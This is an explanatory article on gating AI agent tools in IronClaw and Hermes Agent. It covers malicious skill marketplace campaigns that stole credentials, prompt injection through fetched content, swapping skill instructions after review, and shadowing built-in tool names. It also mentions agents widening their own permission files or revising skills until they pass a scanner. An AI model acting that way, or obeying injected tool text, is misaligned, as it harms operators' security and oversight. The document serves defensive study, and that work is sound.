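# Gating tools that an AI agent writes itself or loads from untrusted sources

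## How an agent comes by new tools, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's instructions. The model alone produces only text, so to read a file, search the web or pay a bill, the agent calls a *tool*, which is a named function that performs the action. An agent's makers ship it with tools they wrote and maintain themselves. Many agents can also load new tools during use from folders, public marketplaces and outside servers, and some can write their own.

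*Gating* means making a tool that the agent wrote or loaded from an untrusted source pass a set of checks before the agent can register, publish or call it. Such a tool needs more checks than a shipped one, because no one has yet decided to trust it. A shipped tool's makers control its code, and whoever installed the product has already decided to trust them.

### One tool call, from start to finish

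The *host* is the program that runs the agent. It passes messages to and from the model, keeps the secrets and carries out the calls. The *operator* is the person or organisation that configures the host and is responsible for what the agent does. *IronClaw*, a personal assistant written in Rust, is one such host. NEAR AI publishes its source code on GitHub as nearai/ironclaw. Other packages with the same name are unrelated.

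Suppose a user asks what a file called notes.txt contains.

1. The host sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the parameters that the tool accepts. The host draws the list from its *tool registry*, which in IronClaw is literally a table with names on one side and tools on the other.
2. The model outputs a request: the name `read_file`, with the path of the file as its argument. Nothing has happened yet. This is still text.
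3. The host looks up `read_file` in the registry. If the tool requires approval, the host asks the user.
4. The host runs the code that it found under that name, and the code reads the file.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes an answer.

The model picks a tool by its name and description and never sees the code, so whoever controls the code registered under a name controls what the call does. A new tool that takes an existing tool's name is *shadowing* it. The model also reads the tool's result as text, so a tool that fetches web pages or emails brings strangers' writing into the conversation. Some of that writing may be *prompt injection*, text meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

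A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Nous Research's *Creating Skills*, the guide for the company's Hermes Agent, describes a main instruction file called SKILL.md with optional scripts and reference documents beside it. Nous Research recommends a skill when instructions, shell commands and existing tools can do the job, and a tool when the job needs built-in handling of keys or processing that must run exactly the same way every time. A skill may therefore add nothing to the registry, but it changes what the agent does with the tools it already has. Those tools can do a great deal if they include a shell (a tool that runs any command on the computer).

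An *MCP server* is an outside program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The host connects to the server, requests a list of its tools and registers them. According to IronClaw's *Tool System*, the model sees the same interface (a name, a list of parameters and a way to execute) whether a tool comes from an MCP server or runs inside the host's own sandbox. The model therefore can't tell from the interface that an outside program will do the work.

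### Where new tools come from

The simple case is a tool that ships with the agent. IronClaw registers these at start-up, including `http` for web requests and, if the operator wants the agent to write software, `shell`, `write_file` and `apply_patch`.

Marketplaces are the busiest of the other routes. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, the agent that inspired IronClaw. In early 2026 it was open by default, so anyone could upload a skill (The Hacker News, 2026). The cloud company Vercel runs another public registry, skills.sh. IronClaw also gives the model tools to search for, install and activate extensions through conversation, and a similar set for skills. An agent can therefore look for a tool in the middle of a task and install one that its operator has never heard of.

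An agent can also pick up new tools from folders, which are easier to overlook. Nous Research's *Tools Runtime* explains that Hermes Agent, after loading its core tools, loads plugins from the user's folder, the current project and installed Python packages, and that any of these may register more tools. A project plugin can come with a repository that somebody else wrote. IronClaw also accepts new tools dropped in without a restart, which NEAR AI lists as a feature. This is useful, but it also means that anyone with permission to write to a folder may be able to add a tool.

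MCP servers give an agent tools that someone else maintains, often for services such as GitHub, Notion or a database. An agent can also write its own tools.

### How IronClaw builds a tool

IronClaw has a built-in tool named `build_software`. The agent calls it with a plain-language description, such as "a tool that looks up the weather", and may add a type and a programming language. In version 0.24.0, the host asks for approval before it runs `build_software`, unless the user has auto-approved it. Neither the code nor the list of permissions exists yet, so the user is approving only a description of what the agent intends to build.

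The host then sends the description to a language model and asks for a structured specification that lists a short name, the kind of software, the language, the outside code it depends on and the *capabilities* it needs, such as access to the web, files or secrets. If the agent will use the result as a tool, the prompt requires Rust code compiled to WebAssembly (WASM), which runs in a sandbox and can reach outside it only through functions the host provides.

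Next the host creates an empty project folder and starts a loop. The model gets six tools: `shell`, `read_file`, `write_file`, `list_dir`, `apply_patch` and `http`, which fetches documentation and dependencies. It also gets a page of instructions with the available host functions, sample code and a template for the tool's *permission file*, which lists the domains, methods and credentials requested for the tool. The model fills in this file as well as writing the code. The template contains one web host with a path, access to the workspace (the agent's own store of notes and files) and one named secret.

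In each round the model calls some of the six tools, and the host runs them and returns the results. If the output contains words such as "error:" or "failed", the host marks the build as in its fixing phase. The host stops if the model answers twice with text before calling any tool, or after ten rounds or ten minutes. The function that runs the tools has no approval step, so the single approval at the start covers many shell commands.

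At the end of the loop, the host relies on the model's own report to decide whether the build succeeded. It records a success if the model has used at least one tool and replies with a phrase such as "build complete" or "all tests pass", or with any text containing the word "complete". Even a reply that called the build "incomplete" would count. The result's test counts are zero because the loop never fills them in, and the summary sent back to the agent leaves out the permission file.

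The code does not make clear whether the new tool enters the registry at this point. The notes at the top of the same source file list registration as a step, and the default settings switch automatic registration on, but the loop marks every result as not registered. The list of build steps in a neighbouring file of IronClaw includes a check that the tool complies with the required interface, but the loop does not call that check. To find out when an agent-written tool becomes callable, an operator can build a harmless one and check.

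### Three causes of harm

The obvious cause is an author who writes a tool or skill to harm whoever installs it. Such an author wants the agent's access to files, logged-in accounts and the keys held on its host. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no conventional software exploit, because nothing isolates its logic from the agent's authority. Once installed, the skill can act through the agent's authenticated sessions.

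Prompt injection lets an outsider do damage without publishing any tool. The outsider writes instructions into a web page, an email or a document. If an agent reads and follows them, it acts with its operator's permissions. A new tool would be valuable to the outsider because it stays in the registry and can run again later, perhaps for a different user, whereas an injected instruction may stop working when the conversation ends. IronClaw's builder is exposed to this because the model can fetch web pages while writing code. The host passes every result through a safety layer with injection checks switched on, and NEAR AI describes these defences as pattern detection, sanitising and policy rules. They are worth having, but they don't justify skipping the checks on the finished tool.

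An agent can also cause harm without an adversary. It may misread the documentation and call the endpoint that deletes a record instead of the one that displays it. It may copy an entire permission template and so request access to files the job doesn't need. It may also exceed its task, for example by widening a permission file that blocked a request, or by publishing a useful tool without being asked. In these cases, a new tool gives the agent a way around an obstacle, but the agent doesn't profit as a thief would.

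Distinguishing these causes matters because a check can be strong against one and nearly useless against another. A malware scan may detect password-stealing code from a known criminal group but is unlikely to catch an honest mistake. By contrast, a limit on the domains a tool can reach works the same way whatever the motive.

### Permission and containment

*Permission* determines whether a process may attempt an action. The host consults a rule or asks a person, then proceeds or refuses. *Containment* limits what the process can reach, whatever it attempts. People often confuse the two, and a gate based on that confusion will have a security hole.

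IronClaw can restrict a WASM tool much more tightly than an MCP server. A WASM tool can access only what its permission file lists, so a tool whose file lists one web host can reach only that host. IronClaw adds credentials to the tool's requests, and the tool's code never sees them. IronClaw's documentation describes an MCP server as an "external process with full system access (no sandbox)". The server manages its own credentials, and IronClaw cannot prevent it from leaking them. An operator can still require approval for every call to the server, but approval does not limit what the server's process does during or between calls. NEAR AI recommends WASM tools for sensitive credentials, such as those for banking or sending email, and MCP servers for quick prototypes or where a good server already exists.

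Containment without permission fails too. A perfectly sandboxed tool that holds a legitimate key to an accounting service can delete the accounts.

The sandbox around a finished tool also doesn't contain the shell commands that compile it. The source code of IronClaw (version 0.22.0) describes the shell and file tools as intended to run in separate Docker containers (walled-off environments on the same machine) unless the operator allows them to run locally. Whether a build is contained therefore depends on a setting that someone has to check.

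### Two campaigns on skill marketplaces

Malicious authors are the best documented of the three causes. For Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent he had set up audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent, and Yomtov validated each finding. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. By 16 February 2026, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, about 8 per cent of the more than 10,700 skills then on the marketplace.

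Other teams reported different figures. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender Labs finding that roughly 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads, and Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* reports at least 1,184 malicious skills. The teams counted at different times and probably by different rules, so no single figure is definitive, but all of them show that malicious skills were far from rare.

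The skills looked like things people want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills that claimed to work with Gmail, calendars and other Google services. In the main campaign, the documentation listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install first, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other computers. Limits on what a registered tool may do don't help when a user follows a skill's instructions and pastes a command into a terminal, so a gate could only have stopped those skills before installation.

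One of the six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. It posed as a weather tool, read the file where the agent's host kept its secrets, and sent the contents to an outside address. Ordinary limits would have stopped this one. Storing the secrets out of the skill's reach would have prevented it from reading them, and letting it connect only to a weather service's domain would have kept it from sending them out.

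The skills.sh campaign is more troubling for anyone who relies on checking a tool once. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it. On 2 July 2026 someone created a look-alike of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and cloned its source code, including its skills. By 5 July the skills had appeared on skills.sh as unchanged copies of the real ones, so a reviewer who read the skill files that day would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July the attacker changed the set-up instructions that the skills referred to, so that an agent following them would download and run a program that collected credentials. On Unix and macOS machines, that program checked 127 locations for keys and passwords.

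The skills were on the marketplace's trending list that same day and stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the displayed counters for the whole family had passed 1.7 million installs. That figure adds up installs across many skills, several of which referred to one another, and it does not count unique users. Some of the installs date from before the skills became malicious, and an installed skill did harm only if an agent followed the set-up instructions or ran the altered code. Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

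The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the long-established public index of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within the hour, whereas the skills lasted about three weeks after they turned malicious. One attacker is a small sample, but the gap suggests that skill marketplaces in mid-2026 were monitored less closely than older software indexes. Takedowns also don't remove copies that people have already installed. Users must remove those by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

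### A worked example: fetch_invoice

In this example, the office manager of a small firm (the operator) has set up an agent to help with the books. The firm's suppliers' invoices are stored with an online billing provider, which other programs can reach at api.billing.example. Every month, somebody copies the amounts into a spreadsheet, and the office manager asks the agent to take over this task. It has no suitable tool, so it writes one and names it `fetch_invoice`.

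The tool takes an invoice number, sends a request to api.billing.example and returns the amount, the due date and the supplier's note. The provider requires a billing key with each request and issues only one kind, which can create, change and cancel invoices as well as read them.

Beside the code the agent writes a permission file, modelled on IronClaw's template:

```json
{
    "http": {
        "allowed_endpoints": [
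            {"host": "api.billing.example", "path_prefix": "/v1/"}
        ]
    },
    "secrets": {
        "allowed": ["BILLING_KEY"]
    }
}
```

The access described in the file is broader than it looks. The file lists only one host and one secret, but everything the provider offers is under `/v1/`, including customer records and refunds. The file also doesn't specify an HTTP method, the part of a web request that distinguishes reading an invoice from creating or deleting one.

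All three causes of harm can affect this tool. A stranger could upload a marketplace skill that is advertised as fetching invoices but built to send the billing key elsewhere, and the agent might install it instead of writing its own. A supplier, or someone posing as one, could put instructions in the note on an invoice, which the agent will read every month. Or the agent could decide on its own that it would be helpful for the tool to mark each invoice as paid after copying the amount.

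## Sorting tools by origin and scanning them before use

### Whether to admit tools that the agent wrote

The office manager could avoid every risk of `fetch_invoice` by not letting the agent register it. There are good reasons to ban new tools in this way. An operator can check a fixed list of tools once, but that check doesn't cover tools added later while the agent works. A ban also makes many of the other checks unnecessary, and an operator could misconfigure any of those. An agent that does the same few jobs every month loses little, because a person can write the occasional missing tool.

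An agent with a shell can get around a ban on registering tools it writes itself. It can write a script and run it to get the same result, and the host then has no permission file to enforce and the operator has no registry entry to inspect. The ban therefore works only if the operator also removes the shell or strictly contains it, and an agent that writes software can hardly work without a shell.

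A middle course is to let the agent propose tools and have a person approve each one. When a user turns on Hermes Agent's `skills.write_approval` setting, the host holds back every skill that the agent creates, changes or deletes, and the user can read a line-by-line comparison before approving or rejecting it. Nous Research's user guide, *Skills System*, suggests the setting for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned. The setting is off by default, which lets the agent write skills without approval, including during a background review that runs after it has answered the user.

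Approval takes time, and it is only as good as the approver's understanding. The office manager can't read Rust, so they would approve a page of source code more or less blindly. But anyone can see that a permission file lists one web address and ask why the tool needs everything under that address.

The main reason to admit agent-written tools is that the agent does not have to solve the same problem twice. Nous Research calls skills the agent's "procedural memory". The agent saves a skill when it has worked out a procedure with several steps, found a way past an error or received a correction from the user. Saving tools can also improve security, because a saved tool has a name, a file and fixed text. The host can therefore scan, limit or delete it, which it cannot do with a command that the agent improvises each time.

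A ban seems right for an agent with a short, fixed list of tasks. Human approval is worth the effort when a tool will use a credential or change data, as `fetch_invoice` could. A skill that records the firm's formatting preferences for spreadsheets probably needs neither.

### Assigning a trust level

An operator who admits some tools needs a rule for how suspicious to be of each. Hermes uses a *trust level*, a label that the host gives a skill according to where it came from. Nous Research documents four levels for skills that people install:

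- `builtin` skills ship with Hermes.
- `official` skills are optional extras from the same repository, and Hermes trusts them as much as the built-in ones.
- `trusted` skills come from a few outside repositories, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA.
- `community` covers everything else, including most marketplaces and any skill fetched from a web address.

The source code has a further level, `agent-created`, for what the agent writes itself.

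A label like this is only as reliable as the evidence for it. A skill's own description is poor evidence because the skill's author wrote it. For example, the header of a Hermes skill has an author field where anyone can enter any name. A skill can also borrow another's identity by copying its text, as with the look-alike Paperclip skills on skills.sh, whose text was at first identical to that of the real ones.

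The host needs to record a tool's origin itself when it fetches the files. When Hermes installs a skill from GitHub or a web address, it writes the source address into a lock file, together with the time, the scanner's version, its findings and a *content hash*. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the files, which changes if any of them changes. Hermes sets the trust level from the recorded source. According to a comment in *Skills Guard*, the source file of Hermes's scanner, the host must recognise official skills by where they came from, not by an identifier that a user can choose. The code also compares repository names exactly, so a repository gains no trust from having a name that begins like a trusted one. For a skill listed on the skills.sh marketplace, the code checks the underlying repository, and the listing itself adds no trust. The Paperclip look-alikes would therefore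 have counted as `community`.

The list of trusted repositories is hard-coded in Hermes, so an organisation that wants to add its own has to get a change accepted into Hermes. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents the agent from making a source trusted by changing a user setting.

Trusting tools based on their folder would fail in Hermes, even though location is easy to check. Bundled skills, marketplace skills and the agent's own skills all live under the same folder, and the agent can modify or delete any of them.

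One part of Hermes does base trust on location. *Hooks* are small programs that run on certain events in the gateway, the part of Hermes that connects the agent to messaging services. According to *Security*, Nous Research's guide to Hermes's defences, the gateway loads every valid hook in a particular folder when it starts, without a prompt, and runs the hooks with its own privileges. Nous Research chose this deliberately, arguing that the operator owns the folder and that anyone who can write there can already run code through the neighbouring configuration file, so another consent step would add friction but no protection.

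That argument holds for human intruders but is less convincing for the agent, which works in the operator's files on the operator's behalf. Nous Research describes the hooks folder as "ordinary writable state" and notes that Hermes's restrictions on writing files are not a hard boundary. A file's presence in the folder therefore doesn't prove that the operator put it there. If an operator wants location to count as evidence, the agent's process must not be able to write to the folder, which requires a separate user account or a container. The lock file and any other record that the trust level depends on need the same protection.

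Hermes keeps a hash of each bundled skill as it was delivered. If the copy on disk no longer matches, Hermes treats the skill as modified by the user and stops updating it, which protects people's changes. But the hash doesn't show whether a person or the agent made the change. A cautious host would lower an edited skill to the trust level of whoever edited it, so a built-in skill edited by the agent would become `agent-created`.

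When a user starts Hermes in a downloaded repository that contains skills, Hermes reports how many it found but doesn't load them until the user marks the repository as trusted. Scheduled jobs follow the user's decision and can't mark a repository as trusted themselves. Because any update can change a repository's contents, Hermes also scans each project skill before listing it and again whenever its text changes. If the scanner flags a skill as dangerous, Hermes hides it from the agent and won't load it, even if the user has trusted the repository.

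### Hermes Agent's install policy

Hermes considers more than a skill's trust level when deciding whether to install it. According to MolTrust, a company that read Hermes's installation code, Hermes fetches the skill, quarantines it, scans it, and consults its policy, then either installs the skill or blocks it and logs the attempt.

The scan produces a list of findings, each with a severity, and the host reduces the list to one of three verdicts. A single critical finding makes the skill *dangerous*. If there is no critical finding but at least one of high severity, the verdict is *caution*. Otherwise the skill is *safe*, which may still mean that the scanner noted some medium or low findings. The policy then combines the verdict with the trust level:

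| Origin of the skill | If the scan says safe | If it says caution | If it says dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships with Hermes (`builtin`) | let in | let in | let in |
| One of the few listed repositories (`trusted`) | let in | let in | keep out, with no override |
| Any other outside source (`community`) | let in | keep out, but the user can override | keep out, with no override |
| Written by the agent (`agent-created`) | let in | let in | ask first |

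The table comes from an unofficial copy of *Skills Guard*, which may be older than the code Nous Research now distributes. The official documentation matches the table on built-in skills and flagged community skills. It describes the policy for `trusted` sources only as more permissive than the one for `community` sources, and its own table of trust levels has no row for agent-created skills.

Hermes allows `builtin` skills (the top row) whatever the scanner finds, and it treats official optional skills the same way. The reasoning is that a user who distrusts Nous Research's skills has no reason to trust its scanner either.

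A high-severity finding doesn't prevent installation of a `trusted` skill, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a critical finding does. This limit is sensible because even a well-known repository can be broken into. The NVIDIA skills also carry a digital signature, which shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is harmless.

Hermes automatically allows a `community` skill only if its verdict is safe. It blocks the skill on a caution verdict, but a user who has reviewed the skill can override the block with `--force`. This option has no effect on a dangerous verdict for either `community` or `trusted` skills. Nous Research confirms this rule in its current documentation.

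The community label also limits what a skill can do after installation. Skills can contain small shell commands that Hermes runs automatically while loading the text, if the user has turned that feature on. According to Nous Research, Hermes never runs these commands for a skill installed from a community source, even if the user overrode the scanner to install it.

The bottom row treats the agent's own work differently. A safe or caution verdict lets the skill in, and even a dangerous one leads only to what the code calls *ask*. The meaning of "ask" seems to have varied. Nous Research's configuration guide describes an approval prompt that shows the user the scanner's reasons. A comment in the unofficial copy of the code describes an error that goes back to the agent, which may then try again without the flagged content. The prompt leaves the decision to a person, while the error lets the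 agent revise its own text until it passes the scan, possibly without anyone else knowing. The official guide is the better authority, but an operator who relies on this cell should trigger it once with something harmless and check whether the user gets a prompt or the agent gets an error.

In a default installation, however, the bottom row has no effect. Agent-created skills are scanned only if the user turns on a setting called `skills.guard_agent_created`, which Nous Research ships switched off. Without a scan there is no verdict, so the agent's own skills are accepted as if they had come from Nous Research.

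A policy table can also differ from what the host does if another rule runs first. *Skills Guard*, a GitHub issue by teknium1 named after the scanner, describes an earlier version in which the table allowed built-in skills with any verdict, but an older rule rejected everything dangerous before the program consulted the table. This kept users from installing an official email skill, because it mentioned Hermes's configuration file and a common command for installing Python software. teknium1 proposed consulting the table first and letting `--force` override every block. The current code consults the table first, but it doesn't let `--force` override every block, at least for `community` and `trusted` skills.

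Comments can be just as misleading. According to the notes at the top of the copied source file, any finding blocks a community skill, but the code below them ignores medium and low findings. An auditor should therefore try all twelve cells with test skills rather than rely on reading the table.

### Why the agent's own skills get an easier ride

A host may block a stranger's skill on a "caution" verdict but allow its own agent's skill with the same findings, odd as this looks. Nous Research says it leaves the scan off for agent-written skills because it raised too many false alarms. Ordinary work often involves the folder that holds login keys or mentions the name of a secret, and the scanner flagged the resulting skills too often.

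A better argument is that a skill the agent writes itself adds little to what the agent can already do. If the agent has a shell, it can run a command whether or not it may save that command in a skill, so blocking the skill only stops the agent from keeping the command for later. The likely motives also differ. A stranger who publishes a skill on a marketplace may be a thief, as the ClawHavoc campaign showed, whereas the user's own agent wrote its skill while doing a job the user gave it.

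Sorting tools by origin has a weak point: it assumes that the agent is the sole author of the skills it writes. An agent writes a skill after reading web pages, emails and other people's documentation, and some of that text can end up in the skill. An injected instruction saved in the skill then carries a more trusted label than the page it came from. The skill may also run in a scheduled job that nobody is watching.

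With Hermes's default settings, the agent can write a skill during its background review and use it the next day without the user knowing it exists, whereas a person who installs a community skill has at least seen its name and chosen to install it. If the agent misunderstood something when it wrote the skill, it will probably misunderstand it again when it uses the skill.

azlabs, a developer's blog, describes a system that started from Hermes's library of threat patterns and came to the opposite policy. It has the same four levels, but agent-created skills get the "highest scrutiny", and the host blocks them for any finding of high or critical severity. On paper that is the same threshold as for community skills, so azlabs treats the agent as a stranger.

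The azlabs rule is the safer default for anything that holds a credential, runs unattended or serves more than one person. Hermes's leniency is reasonable for written instructions on a personal machine, where the agent already has a shell and its owner follows its work. Even there, turning the scan off entirely is hard to justify, because a false alarm that produces a prompt takes the user a few seconds to handle. If there are too many false alarms, it is better to improve the scan's patterns.

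### What a scanner examines

Most of this reading has to be automated, because there are too many skills for any team of reviewers to read closely, and the team couldn't keep up with new versions. VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware, has analysed 35,878 skills.

The simplest method is to search for patterns. Hermes's scanner compares each line of a skill's text files with a long list of expressions that have often appeared in malicious material. The categories include sending secrets to an outside address, deleting large numbers of files, instructing the agent to ignore its rules, and making a program restart after a reboot. The scanner also looks for invisible characters, which can hide text from a human reader while the model still receives it.

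Another set of checks covers the skill's package rather than its wording. Hermes flags links that lead outside the skill's own folder, skills with unusually many or unusually large files, and compiled programs, which don't belong in a folder of instructions. These checks are crude, but their findings are hard to dispute. If a skill for formatting dates contains a compiled program, the reviewer has good reason to ask its author why.

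Pattern matching is fast, takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and can identify the exact line that matched. But it doesn't account for the line's purpose, so a command matches whether a guide warns against running it or a skill runs it. The official email skill in teknium1's report only mentioned a file and an installation command, and according to teknium1, most of the official optional skills mention one or the other.

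More elaborate scanners break a program down into its operations and trace how data moves between them. This can distinguish a tool that only reads a password file from one that also sends the contents out in a web request. It works less well on skills, because much of a skill is ordinary English addressed to a model, and English has no fixed structure to trace.

For that part, a host can use a language model as the reader. Hermes does this for shell commands, but its skill scanner described above does not. According to Nous Research, in Hermes's default mode a second model judges each command that matches a danger pattern, approving the harmless ones, refusing the clearly dangerous ones and leaving the doubtful ones to the user. A model can detect that a weather skill has no reason to ask for a wallet password, which no list of patterns would cover. However, it may judge the same text differently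 on different days, and the text may contain instructions aimed at it.

Hermes can run a second check with NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator, which looks for leaked personal data, hidden characters, faulty scripts and licence problems, and runs a security scan. Nous Research made this check advisory because it has known false alarms, such as flagging example email addresses in documentation. Hermes prints the findings before the user confirms the installation, but they don't block it. If SkillEvaluator isn't installed, Hermes skips the check without a message, so an operator who relies on it should confirm that SkillEvaluator is installed.

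### Running a tool before trusting it

All of these methods examine a tool's text, whereas a test run shows what the tool does. The host runs the tool in a sandbox with false credentials and a plausible task, and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Malware analysts call this *detonation*. If a tool that is supposed to fetch the weather opens the secrets file during the test, the test has exposed it, even if its code looked harmless.

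SkillDetonate, a research system, applies this idea to agent skills. In its developers' tests, it detected 97 per cent of synthetic attacks, with about 2 per cent false positives, and 87 per cent of real malicious skills. The same study found static scanners, which read a skill without running it, unreliable against disguised skills.

The lower figure is the better guide for an operator, but it may still be too high, because researchers can test a system only on skills already known to be malicious, and those are presumably easier to recognise.

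If a system with these rates scanned 10,000 skills, of which 8 per cent were malicious (roughly the share that Koi found on ClawHub in February 2026), it would catch 696 of the 800 malicious skills and miss 104. It would also flag 184 of the 9,200 harmless ones, assuming that the 2 per cent false-positive rate applies to harmless skills in general. About four in five flagged skills would be malicious, and the malicious share among the skills that passed would fall to a little over 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but someone who installed fifty of the skills that passed would still have a roughly even chance of getting at least one malicious one.

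If only 1 per cent of the skills were malicious, the system would catch 87 and flag 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false. The fewer malicious skills a source contains, the more of the reviewers' time goes on harmless ones. This is a reason to test-run marketplace skills first.

A test run shows only what the tool did with one task, on one day, in one environment, and the tool may behave differently under other conditions. An agent also doesn't follow written instructions in exactly the same way each time. A test run can therefore supplement, but not replace, limits on what the tool may access.

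### When the content changes after the review

The checks described so far examine a tool at one point in time, so they don't cover later changes. Hermes partly addresses this with content hashes. On request, it compares each installed marketplace skill with the current version at the source and reports which ones have changed. It can also rescan them all. Running both commands occasionally is an easy safeguard for a user who has forgotten about a skill installed months ago.

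A hash covers only the files that the host stored, but a skill can send the agent to a web page outside those files. The skills.sh attacker exploited this. The security firm AIR demonstrated the same weakness with its own test skill, whose linked content changed after the review. AIR claims that 26,000 agents were involved.

Marketplace reviewers can't fix this by reading more carefully, because nothing malicious is there yet on the day of the review. The operator can refuse skills that send the agent to an outside page for instructions, or save a copy of that page, review it with the rest of the skill, and have the agent read the copy. Hermes partly does the latter. For skills from GitHub or a web address, it fetches the supporting files that the skill names in a few permitted folders and scans them with the main text. Tying an approval to one exact version prevents silent changes to the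 stored files, but not to pages on someone else's website. For those pages, the host has to control what the agent fetches when it runs the skill.

### The result for fetch_invoice

Suppose the office manager's host follows Hermes's policy and has the scan of agent-created tools switched on. The host ran the build, so its own records show that the agent wrote `fetch_invoice`, and it assigns the tool the level `agent-created`. It would assign the same level even if the agent had named the billing provider as the author.

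The scanner reads the Rust source that the host will compile into the tool. It finds a web request to one address and code that picks three fields out of the reply. The code contains no instructions to the agent. It also contains no key, because the host will add the billing key to the request later. The scanner rates the tool *safe*. In a test run with a made-up invoice and a fake key, the tool contacts only api.billing.example.

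If the agent had written a script that read the billing key directly, the same scanner would probably have flagged it as dangerous. It is hard to tell from a single line of text whether a tool is reading a secret for a legitimate purpose or stealing it.

Hermes's policy and the stricter one at azlabs both allow an `agent-created` tool with a safe verdict to be installed. Both results are correct, since the scanner searched for signs of malice and `fetch_invoice` has none. But neither result addresses the tool's main weakness, which is that the permission file and the billing key allow far more than reading invoices.

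## Protecting the names of built-in tools

`fetch_invoice` has passed its scan, but the host should check its name before registering it, because the agent also chose the name.

### Why a name carries authority

The host looks up a tool's code by name. If a new tool shadows the built-in `http`, it receives every later call to `http` and whatever the model puts in that call, with no visible change in the conversation.

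Approval rules also often identify tools by name. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for engineers who run cloud systems, uses such rules. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, an administrator can allow, deny or require approval for tools by name, using an asterisk to match any characters. The rules cover every tool, however it was added, so existing rules also apply to new tools.

For each call, the host checks the deny rules, then the allow rules, then the ask rules. A tool that matches an allow rule runs immediately, even in Review mode, where the agent would otherwise wait for a person. If a tool matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, the allow rule applies. Microsoft says this lets a user skip the prompt for a tool they have already checked.

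Suppose the office manager's host worked like this. The agent already has two tools named `fetch_exchange_rate` and `fetch_delivery_date`, and the office manager, tired of approving them, has allowed `fetch_*`. To be careful about money, they have also told the host to ask before running anything that matches `*invoice*`. The new tool, `fetch_invoice`, uses a key that can cancel invoices. It matches both rules and therefore runs without a prompt. It gets a permission that the office manager meant for the other two tools, even though there was no attack and no tool lost its name.

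Allow rules should therefore contain full names. Wildcards do much less damage in ask and deny rules, where an overly broad pattern only causes an extra prompt or a blocked call. An operator of Azure SRE Agent can also add an ask rule for `*`, so that any tool with a new name triggers a prompt until someone allows it by its full name. This helps only in Review mode, because in Autonomous mode the host approves such calls itself. Without the `*` rule, a new tool runs without a prompt if it matches no pattern and nobody has marked it as needing approval.

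Full names prevent this kind of accident, but they also make each name more valuable, because an allow rule for `http` permits whatever code the registry holds under that name. The rule may also apply to agents other than the one it was written for. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, applies the user's permission rules to calls from subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

### IronClaw's check, step by step

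The source code of IronClaw 0.22.0 contains a fixed list of 42 protected names, including `shell`, `http`, `write_file`, `memory_write` and the names of most tools that manage other tools. According to a comment above it, the list stops a tool built or installed later from replacing a "security-critical built-in".

The host also keeps a *startup set*, which is a record of the names it registered while starting. Nearly all built-in tools go through a special startup function that adds the tool to the registry and its name to the startup set, without any check. Other tools go through the ordinary registration function, which works as follows:

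1. It reads the new tool's name.
2. It checks whether that name is both on the protected list and in the startup set.
3. If so, it writes a warning to the log and stops, and the existing tool keeps the name.
4. If not, it puts the new tool in the registry, replacing any tool that had the name before.

There are four possible cases:

| | Name in the startup set | Name not in the startup set |
|---|---|---|
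| **On the protected list** | refuse | accept |
| **Not on the protected list** | accept and replace the built-in tool | accept |

The check works as intended for the case in the top left cell. A test in the same file registers the real `echo` tool, tries to register a fake one over it, and confirms that the real one is still there.

The top right cell applies when a built-in tool is off. If the operator doesn't allow local tools, IronClaw's main process can start without `shell` and the file tools. The name `shell` is then still on the protected list but not in the startup set, so the registry will accept another tool under that name. The same is true of the image tools, which the host can't register without an API key.

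Reusing the name of a disabled built-in tool can be harmful even though there is no active tool to replace. The operator's approval rules and the agent's saved skills may still refer to `shell`. Someone who turned off the shell for safety would not expect a different tool to inherit its name and permissions.

By contrast, the name of a built-in tool stays protected if the host removes the tool after startup, because the removal function takes the tool out of the registry but leaves its name in the startup set. Whether the name of a disabled tool is available therefore depends on when the host disabled it, which an operator is unlikely to know.

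The bottom left cell contains built-in tools missing from the list. In version 0.22.0, these include the tools that upgrade an extension, list stored secrets, delete stored secrets and read a job's events. The ordinary registration function would let a new tool replace any of them.

The list seems to have become incomplete as the program grew. In IronClaw 0.5.0, its 29 names exactly matched the 29 built-in tools registered in the same file. By version 0.22.0, NEAR AI had added 13 names to the list but more than 13 tools to the program. Lists maintained by hand tend to become outdated like this, because forgetting an entry causes no error and fails no test. It would be safer for the program to derive the list from the tools themselves.

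`build_software`, the tool that writes other tools, is on the protected list, but the host registers it through the ordinary function, which doesn't add names to the startup set. The tool therefore lacks the protection that its place on the list suggests.

This may also explain why the check requires both conditions. If being on the list were enough for refusal, the ordinary function would also refuse the real `build_software`. A better design would send every built-in tool through the startup function and then refuse any name that is on the list or in the startup set. This would close all of the gaps above.

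Version 0.5.0 implemented the same rule differently. Its startup function recorded only names on the protected list, and its registration function then checked only the set of recorded names.

All of this describes a program that NEAR AI has since replaced. Version 1.0.0, a complete rebuild, came out on 27 July 2026, and according to NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026), the company no longer publishes the old program. The release notes list twelve bundled extensions, including Gmail, GitHub and Slack, but don't mention protected names. An operator who runs a 1.x version should test for this protection by registering a harmless tool under the name of a built-in one, once with the built-in tool on and once with it off, and seeing which one runs.

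### Reporting a refusal

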